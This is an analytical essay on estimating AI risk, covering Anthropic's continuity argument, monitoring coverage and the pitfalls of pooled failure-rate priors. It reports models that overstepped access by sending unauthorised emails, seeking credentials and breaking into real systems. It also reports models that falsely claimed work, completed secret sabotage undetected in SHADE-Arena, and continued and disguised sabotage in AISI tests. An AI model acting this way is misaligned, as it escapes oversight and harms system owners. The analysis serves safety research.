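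The April update briefly extrapolates to future models. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but rated its risk higher because it was more capable. A much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be rated riskier still. Anthropic concludes that it has to improve its safeguards faster as capabilities grow. The earlier formula for harmful failures showed the same effect, with greater ability outweighing a lower tendency to misbehave.

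Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the August rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger thezvi adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

Model 2 was a smaller step than Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested how often its models could find the cause of technical problems that its staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, Mythos Preview 54.8 and Model 2 62.8. Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others. If Anthropic wanted to sell Model 2 in Europe with Mythos 5 as the reference, the model could fail the EU test just by scoring clearly higher on a single relevant benchmark.

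When OpenAI simulates successive models, it uses the old model as a baseline, not as evidence that the new one is safe. Google DeepMind has published less about loss of control. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds no substantive analysis of it in the Gemini 3.1 system card.

### The continuity argument

Sabotage that leads to a catastrophe has never happened, so there are no failures to count. Anthropic relies partly on a continuity argument instead, which is the argument that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models proved safe in use. The February report applies it to dangerous goals that a model would pursue consistently and in many situations:

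1. If earlier models had had such goals, they could not have hidden them, given how widely people used and studied them.
2. Nobody saw signs of such goals.
3. Anthropic's training therefore tends to produce models without them.
4. The new model comes from similar training and isn't dramatically more capable.
5. It is therefore unlikely to have such goals.

Anthropic treats this as a prior expectation and then tests the new model. It warns that this reasoning is "not a fully general form of argument", because nobody can use it to show in advance that all future models will be safe.

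How much the argument is worth depends on two probabilities. Let d be the probability that people would have noticed if the earlier model had had dangerous goals, and s the probability that the new model resembles the earlier one in this respect. Suppose that, before seeing any record, an analyst gives a probability q that Anthropic's training produces models with such goals. After one model with a clean record, this falls to

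q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + 1 − q]

For the new model, the analyst uses this lower figure with probability s and goes back to q otherwise. With an invented q of 10 per cent, the probability that the new model has dangerous goals is:

| | New model very probably similar (s = 90%) | As likely as not (s = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals would probably have been noticed (d = 90%) | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Goals would probably have been missed (d = 30%) | 7.5% | 8.6% |

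The argument reduces the estimated risk to a fifth if both premises are strong. If either is weak, most of the benefit disappears, and here poor detection removes more of it than doubtful similarity does.

A longer series of safe models doesn't necessarily help. If each model gave people a separate chance to notice, five clean records would reduce the probability for the training process from 10 to 1.8 per cent, with d at 30 per cent. But if people missed the first model's goals because of a blind spot in their monitoring, they would probably miss the same goals in the next four, and the figure would stay at about 7 per cent.

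### Could earlier models have hidden dangerous goals?

The evidence for this premise was good for Opus 4. Anthropic used the SHADE-Arena test, which gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another model watches for anything suspicious. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4 never completed the harmful task undetected, whereas the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, did so 11 per cent of the time. Opus 4 kept mentioning the harmful task in its reasoning, even though it was instructed not to. But when the models could reason in private, Opus 4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for Sonnet 3.7.

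Later models have become better at hiding suspicious actions. According to the February report, Opus 4.6 was significantly stronger than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. The April update says that Mythos Preview still struggled with subtlety, but less than its predecessors. Each new model becomes one of the earlier models in the next continuity argument, so the first premise weakens with every generation that is better at hiding such actions.

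A model might also behave well for months because the consequences of being caught would be too serious. Anthropic accepts that this is possible in principle, and that a clean record would then prove little, but argues that models at the level of Opus 4.6 would very probably have made some clumsy attempts to misbehave first, which people would have noticed. thezvi is less sure, because a model clever enough to foresee the consequences of being caught might not try anything until well after it could succeed.

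Detection also depends on how much people look at. In February, a monitoring model checked at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands that Claude produced for most Anthropic employees. On 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, it caught 91 per cent. If it had looked at exactly one action in ten, it would have caught a single harmful action about 9 per cent of the time. With 30 separate harmful actions, the chance of catching at least one would be about 94 per cent. (The true figures should be somewhat higher, because the monitor also read the actions leading up to each one it checked.)

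This kind of monitoring could well reveal a goal that a model pursues all the time, but could easily miss rare misbehaviour in unusual situations. Anthropic draws the same distinction and is less confident about the rare kind. The monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week, but after further automatic filtering a researcher read about 20 transcripts. thezvi points out that in the August figures, the second filter removed most of the genuine attacks in two of the test sets.

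### What counts as a sign?

Anthropic had seen many cases of misbehaviour before the summer of 2026. Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission, and it aggressively sought login credentials. Anthropic thinks these cases are explained well by the model simply trying to finish its assigned task, so it doesn't count them as signs of a hidden goal.

This is a reasonable reading of each case, but it makes the second premise narrower than it sounds, because a record without signs of hidden goals can still include dangerous behaviour. A model could do a great deal of damage just by trying too hard to finish its task. thezvi makes this objection about the July break-in at Hugging Face, where much of the harm was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

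Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions. Anthropic distinguishes consistent goals from misbehaviour in particular situations, so it can accept these results without giving up the premise of its continuity argument. But the argument then provides little reassurance about behaviour that appears only in some situations.

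### How similar is similar enough?

Anthropic warns in its reports that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so the reports' conclusions don't automatically apply to similar later models. This is a strong reason to doubt the premise that models trained in similar ways will behave similarly.

The February report describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models. Small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce consistent or well-hidden goals. One model trained to pursue a hidden goal readily confessed to it until the researchers gave it intensive further training not to. Consistent hidden goals may therefore be hard to produce by accident, even if behaviour is sensitive to small changes. But most of these experiments used older and weaker models, and the April update says this significantly limits how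 far the findings apply to Mythos Preview.

In the same update, Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight overall because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It still saw some value in the argument because it thought the parts of training most relevant to alignment had changed less. The public version leaves out some details that would let outsiders judge this.

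Tests by the UK's AISI suggest that at least one tendency did change. AISI started models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview continued twice as often as its predecessors and frequently tried to disguise what it was doing. It didn't start any sabotage of its own when given ordinary research tasks. An analyst who expected it to behave like earlier models would have correctly predicted that it wouldn't start sabotage, but would have expected it to continue sabotage at half the actual rate.

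Anthropic tests each new model's alignment directly, which should catch some of the changes that the continuity argument misses. However, these tests aren't independent of older models' track record. Anthropic uses older Claude models to run and grade many of the tests, and it trusts them partly because they have behaved well in use. A hidden problem in the older models could affect both the track record and the tests. As its main safeguard, Anthropic has staff spend dozens of hours checking the graders' work.

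Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also warns that misalignment could spread between copies of a model while it is in use, a risk that tests before release can't fully address. This becomes more likely as developers give models lasting memory, access to more of the company's information and the ability to keep learning. A new model could then start out just like its predecessor and still end up behaving differently. Redwood says Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview was the only company risk report that had explicitly discussed this risk.

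### After the incidents of summer 2026

The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* goes through the August report claim by claim. The report's central claim is that models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining the people and systems that oversee them. The continuity argument depends on this claim, because a lack of bad signs is weak evidence if models could have hidden them. The post also notes that the break-in at Hugging Face made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would arise only if someone deliberately trained a model for it. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of the July incident in AISI's tests when it published the report.

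Anthropic's own four incidents are weak evidence against the premise that models can't hide dangerous goals. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and the evidence was in the transcripts. In one case, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then convinced itself that they weren't, according to Anthropic's account, which is quoted in a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar.

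But nobody read those transcripts in time. According to the letter, the first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Even a model that is bad at hiding its behavior can escape notice if nobody checks. thezvi counts 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet, and asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice something worse.

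This is the most serious consequence for the continuity argument because it lowers d, the probability that people would have noticed. The August report covers events up to 15 July, when Anthropic's record would have looked free of such break-ins, although its models had already broken into real systems. But a hidden goal that a model pursued everywhere would have left far more traces than a few break-ins among many thousands of test runs, so the incidents are stronger evidence that monitoring misses rare events than that it misses constant ones.

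Monitoring can also miss a company's own mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February safety verdict as a result. An analyst who used the February verdict as a prior would have wrongly believed that the safeguards were running. A similar mistake could make an EU reference model look safer than it is.

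The second premise, that nobody saw signs, still holds for consistent hidden goals but not for reckless behaviour with serious consequences. Anthropic judged the behaviour in its four incidents misaligned, and it resembled the earlier overeagerness on a larger scale. The emails and credentials now look like early signs of the break-ins, even if they weren't signs of a hidden goal. An analyst should therefore expect some recklessness from the next model unless there is evidence that Anthropic has trained it away.

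The incidents are limited evidence against the similarity premise. Before release, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well in its alignment tests as the older Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 later attacked a real software project in AISI's test. Similar scores evidently didn't rule out serious misbehaviour, although this doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 would have done the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also stresses that the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weaker evidence about the version that the public uses.

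The break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models, but it still reduced Anthropic's confidence in its own models. This makes sense if both companies train their models in broadly similar ways. A developer that counts the good behavior of rivals' models as evidence about its own must also count their bad behavior, so the relevant history for a continuity argument includes the worst failures of comparable models at other companies.

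## Is any pooled prior defensible for a new frontier model?

Companies and regulators let evidence carry over when a new model closely resembles an old one. A sceptic can reply that frontier models never resemble each other closely enough for a failure rate to carry over. The argument has three premises:

1. A pooled failure rate is a valid prior only if the new model is exchangeable with the models in the pool, perhaps after the analyst has adjusted for known differences.
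2. Successive frontier models differ in capabilities, safeguards and usage, all of which affect how often a deployed system fails.
3. These have changed together over only a few generations, so nobody can separate their effects well enough to make the adjustment.

Therefore no pooled rate is a valid prior for a new frontier model.

This is nearly right about the failure rate of a whole AI system. But historical data may still be usable in other parts of a risk estimate, because the estimate also depends on things that change much more slowly than AI models.

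### Does the new model have to be exchangeable?

Old data can be useful even if the models aren't exchangeable. For example, an analyst who gives the previous model's record reduced weight assumes only that the two models' failure rates are related.

The sceptic can answer that this analyst still treats the changes between model generations as exchangeable. That assumption is easier to believe than equal failure rates, except when a developer does something new.

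So the sceptic's first premise is too strong, but correcting it helps the analyst very little. When models differ as much as successive ChatGPT models do, even a huge record from the previous model provides only about as much information as observing two failures on the new one.

### Do the differences matter?

A new model can differ from the old one in many ways and still fail just as often. For example, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have done work at almost the same rate. If a failure rate is stable, an analyst can use it without knowing why it is stable.

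But nobody knew beforehand which rates would be stable. The rate of lying about tools, also a form of dishonesty, tripled between the same two models.

### Five generations and three factors

To adjust an old failure rate for known differences, an analyst needs to know how much each difference matters. The usual tool is a regression, for example

ln(λ) = α + β₁C + β₂S + β₃U

where λ is the failure rate, C is the model's capability, S is the strength of its safeguards, and U describes how people use it, such as the share of work they give to agents. Each generation provides one data point. Five generations provide five points, and the equation has four unknown numbers (α and the three βs), which leaves one degree of freedom. That is a single spare data point for judging how well the equation fits.

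Recording more incidents from one generation gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate, but those incidents still come from a single combination of capability, safeguards and usage.

With one degree of freedom, an effect has to be 12.7 times its standard error to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with twice when there is plenty of data. Forecast intervals widen for the same reason. If the failure rates scatter around the fitted equation by a typical factor of 1.5, the 95 per cent interval even for a new model with average values of all three factors would run from about 1/280 of the forecast to 280 times the forecast. A new frontier model is more capable than all the earlier ones, so its interval would be wider still.

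Reducing the 12.7 to about 2.2 would take 14 generations. At one every seven weeks, that is about 21 months. In that time, the developer might well have turned its chatbots into agents and changed what counts as a failure.

A pooled prior is harder to defend when capability and safeguards improve together, because the failure record shows only their combined effect. Suppose that in each generation greater capability triples the failure rate and better safeguards halve it, so the rate rises by a factor of 1.5. The record would look the same if greater capability multiplied the rate by 30 and better safeguards divided it by 20. Data on pumps that nobody replaces likewise combine the effects of ageing and improvement.

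An analyst who only needs a forecast could ignore this and project another rise by a factor of 1.5. That works as long as capability and safeguards keep changing together as they have so far. But if the developer releases a more capable model with the old safeguards, the failure rate will either triple or rise thirtyfold, and the analyst can't tell which from the record.

### Changing one thing at a time

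Developers can separate the factors experimentally by running one model with its filters on and off, or by giving two models the same conversations. Two models, two sets of safeguards and two kinds of task make eight combinations, which is more than the historical record of five generations provides. A developer could test them all within weeks. With eight results, the same equation would have four degrees of freedom, and an effect would need to be only 2.8 times its standard error to be statistically significant.

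Some experiments come close to varying only one part of training. In the o3 experiment described earlier, from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the four versions of the model differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they had received.

An effect measured in one family of models may not carry over to another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate o3's shift towards pleasing its grader in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, though this was a course project and Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training for the effect to show. Still, using the size of o3's effect to predict Olmo 3's behavior would have given the wrong answer.

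A controlled comparison also measures an effect only under test conditions. A filter that stops 95 per cent of the harmful answers from a weak model may stop fewer from a model that is better at disguising them. No developer can decide in advance what the public will do with a model, although releasing it first to a small random group of users would give some idea.

Nobody can separate the effects using the historical record, but experiments can separate them at least partly. This still doesn't justify using the pooled rate, because a developer that has tested the new model with its new safeguards has new data on that model and much less need for old failure rates.

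### Capability as a guide

Another option is to use fewer factors. A regression on capability alone has two unknown parameters, so five model generations leave three degrees of freedom, and models from other companies could add data points.

An analyst can measure the capability of a finished model, but has to project it from a trend to choose a prior earlier, for instance while the developer is still planning the safeguards. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

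Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic placed about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on the same scale. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores of Anthropic's most capable models over time, one for the earlier models and one for the later ones. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three models marked the break. Extending the earlier line would have predicted only about a quarter to a half of the later gain.

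The exact size of the break is uncertain because the trend lines are based on few models, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic also doesn't know whether the steeper trend will continue. It attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers and keeps the details confidential, so outsiders had little chance of predicting the break from earlier scores.

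The harder problem is that capability and misbehaviour can vary independently, so even a perfect forecast of capability would not be enough to predict misbehaviour. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model and warns against treating them as its output. AISI's finding of no link between cheating and capability also suggests that misbehaviour need not track capability.

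*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents a small mathematical model that keeps the reward for every response fixed and changes only which responses display a trait, such as flattery. The reward rises in exactly the same way in every version, but the trait may become more or less common depending on which responses display it.

In a simpler invented case, a model can give two answers, A and B, and starts by giving each half the time. The grader rewards A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. Training raises the share of A from 50 to 90 per cent, which raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.82. Flattery rises from 50 to 90 per cent if A is the flattering answer, and falls to 10 per cent if B is. Someone who saw only the reward could not tell which had happened.

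The paper describes the change in a trait with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. When each response's trait score stays fixed, it reads

T_new − T_old = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a response shows it, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that response's probability. A trait spreads if training makes the responses that show it more common. In the invented case, if A is flattering, the covariance is 0.4, which matches the rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

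This suggests predicting a new model's tendencies from its training instead of from its predecessors' failures. In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues published a general framework for doing so. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and says the team tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

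*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominate by the end.

If this holds for frontier models, analysts would have a reason to raise the prior for cheating when they know a developer has greatly increased the variety of its training tasks. Knowing the direction would help even without a precise figure, because past rates for the ChatGPT models did not reliably predict whether the next rate would be higher or lower.

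### Inputs that change slowly

The sceptic's argument mostly holds for how often an AI system fails, but a risk estimate also needs other quantities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk of misuse from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. Several of these depend on criminals, victims and defenders, who don't all change when a company releases a new model.

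An analyst can therefore sort the inputs by how fast they change and choose data for each one separately. In an invented example, a company is about to switch its AI agent to a new model with a new filter, and wants to know how much it will lose each year from criminals who trick the agent into giving them access to customer accounts. The typical errors are rough multiples, so an error of 3 means the true value could easily be three times higher or lower.

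| Input | Estimate | Typical error | Source | Changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 400 | 1.5 | Several years of security logs | Criminals' habits |
| Share in which the model goes along | 2% | 3 | The old model's record | Every model generation |
| Share of those that the filter misses | 20% | 3 | The old filter's record | Every filter update |
| Share of those that staff catch too late | 30% | 1.3 | Response logs | Staffing and procedures |
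| Loss per incident | $200,000 | 2 | Insurance claims | The company's business |

Multiplying the estimates gives 400 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 × $200,000, or $96,000 a year. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, so the result is typically off by a factor of about 6.

More than three quarters of that uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the model and the filter. If the company knew the other three inputs exactly, the typical error would fall only to about 4.7. If it instead ran 1,500 realistic attacks against the new model and filter together, it would expect about six successes. The typical error of the combined success rate would then fall to about 1.5, and that of the total to about 2.6. So the company can take the slow inputs from its records and spend its testing budget on the fast ones.

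But the errors may not be independent. Jackson and colleagues, who ran a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk modelling, note that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The number of pairs that could be linked also grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. In the example, if the errors for the model and the filter always went in the same direction, the total could typically be off by a factor of about 10 instead of 6.

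Some inputs also change faster than they appear to. The share of attacks that staff catch too late depends on how fast both the staff and the attackers work. If criminals start using AI that does in ten minutes what used to take them three hours, staff could respond as quickly as before and still be too late every time. The expected loss would then rise from $96,000 to $320,000. It is safer to record response times in minutes and compare them with a current estimate of how long an attack takes.

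Even the number of attempts may change faster than it used to. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider that AI can draw in less skilled criminals and let each attacker make more attempts. An input that changes slowly may still be badly measured. Workshop participants reported that sources give widely different estimates of damage.

Sorting the inputs also shows when to update each one. The participants generally agreed that analysts should revise a risk model when the evidence changes, for example when a much more capable model appears, and not only on a fixed schedule. For a new model, the company would need to test again how often the model goes along with attackers, but it could keep the insurance data.

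### A baseline without AI

Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI use historical data in much this way. They first draw on past attack rates, case studies and incident reports to estimate the risk in a world with little or no AI use. Experts then estimate the uplift, or how much risk AI adds.

To estimate the uplift, each expert considers about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the expert assumes that it is the hardest one a model can reliably do and estimates, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this model could write a certain kind of malware. These estimates give a curve that converts benchmark results into probabilities, so an analyst can run the benchmark on a new model and read off the new estimate without consulting the experts again.

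Murray and colleagues largely avoid AI failure data. They consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for solid statistics and not necessarily informative about how new models will behave. Their position on the AI itself is therefore close to the sceptic's, although they rely heavily on history for everything else.

They also tested the expert review of the baseline by secretly falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities that one cybersecurity expert had to review, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and spotting a false figure is easier than producing a correct one.

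*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks, with nine experts estimating the uplift. Their judgement in effect replaces the regression on capability, which gets round the shortage of data points. But the curve still links risk to capability, so it can fail to reflect a change in the model's tendencies or safeguards. If a new model can do every task in the series, the analyst also has to extend the curve beyond anything the experts considered.

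The workshop raised the more basic objection that baselines without AI are disappearing. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become harder to find out how often attacks happen without AI as criminals use it in ways that outsiders can't see. Common databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

A baseline that already includes AI's effect leads to double counting. Suppose criminals carried out 1,500 successful attacks last year but would have managed only 1,000 without AI. Experts think a new model will raise the number to 2,000, double what it would be without AI. An analyst who mistakes the 1,500 for the no-AI baseline will double that instead and predict 3,000.

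Data from before criminals had AI would avoid this, but it is getting old, and criminals' methods and targets have changed for other reasons. According to Jackson and colleagues, the only reliable way to estimate uplift may eventually be to recruit people and compare how well they do with and without AI. This can measure uplift in the skills involved in an attack, but it can't show how many criminals would try one.

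Analysts could also drop the baseline without AI and estimate how much the new model adds to the 1,500 attacks that already happen, which in this example is an increase of a third. A developer deciding on a release needs that figure anyway. But this baseline includes whatever current models contribute, so it goes out of date as those models do.

Loss of control never had a baseline, because an AI system can't escape human control in a world without AI. History is more useful for biological weapons because, as Murray and colleagues point out, the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. If ten years passed without an attack, an analyst could rule out a rate above about 0.3 attacks a year with 95 per cent confidence. But that limit applies to a decade when most attackers had no AI or much weaker AI.

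### What else could an analyst use?

A pooled prior can be bad and still be better than the alternatives. The obvious alternative is a vague prior. This works well for common failures that developers can test for safely, because the test results soon outweigh the prior. It works less well for rare failures, where the choice of vague prior still affects the answer.

Suppose an analyst considers every order of magnitude between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million equally likely for a model's failure rate. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 23,000. If the range had stopped at 1 in 10,000, it would be about 1 in 3,700. Both priors look vague, but the second gives an estimate about six times as high.

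Expert judgement can consider information that no failure record contains, such as a developer's plan to give its next model access to customers' servers. The structured method that Murray and colleagues use asks each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. The result may therefore depend heavily on which experts the analyst invites.

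Asking experts doesn't seem to avoid the old data either. The workshop found that experts struggle to give informed estimates without past data to calibrate on, so they draw on the same history that a pooled prior uses, but nobody can see how much weight they give it. An analyst who discounts a record has to state the discount, for example by counting 50 old failures as two, and others can dispute it.

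Asking each expert how their estimate would change if the old failure rate had been twice as high could show how much weight they implicitly give that rate. An expert who would double their estimate is treating the old rate as fully relevant, even if they say the new model is very different.

Analysts have also tried using language models in place of experts. The models are cheap and can answer thousands of questions, but their estimates depend on their training data. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the systems making the estimates are built in the same way as the systems being assessed.

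None of these methods helps with a failure that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group, with experience in insurance, estimate the probability and cost of each.

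American insurers already estimate losses from kinds of terrorist attack that have never happened. A government programme gave them the exact place and time of an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium, and asked for their likely losses. They could work these out from the properties and workers they insured in the area. The probability of an attack is much harder to estimate, and insurers would have the same difficulty pricing a break-in by AI agents. Their records could help them estimate the cost of repairing the servers, but not how often agents would attack them.

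Banded estimates give up precision instead. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues' framework combines bands for likelihood and severity in a ten-level risk matrix. The framework splits the probability of harm into the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm.

Bands suit old data because a failure rate can change substantially and stay in the same band. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten, and the rate typically changes by a factor of two per generation. If the old rate could be anywhere in its band, the new rate will be in the same band about three times out of four after one generation, and about 60 per cent of the time after three. So an old record can be a fair guide to the order of magnitude even when it is almost worthless for a precise estimate, at least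 for routine releases without a big jump.

But bands hide changes that matter. A failure rate may rise from 2 to 9 in 100,000, causing more than four times as much harm, and still stay in the same band. Uncertainty also grows when analysts multiply bands. If each of the three parts is known only to within a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. A developer that must stay below a fixed limit would then often be unable to tell whether it had.
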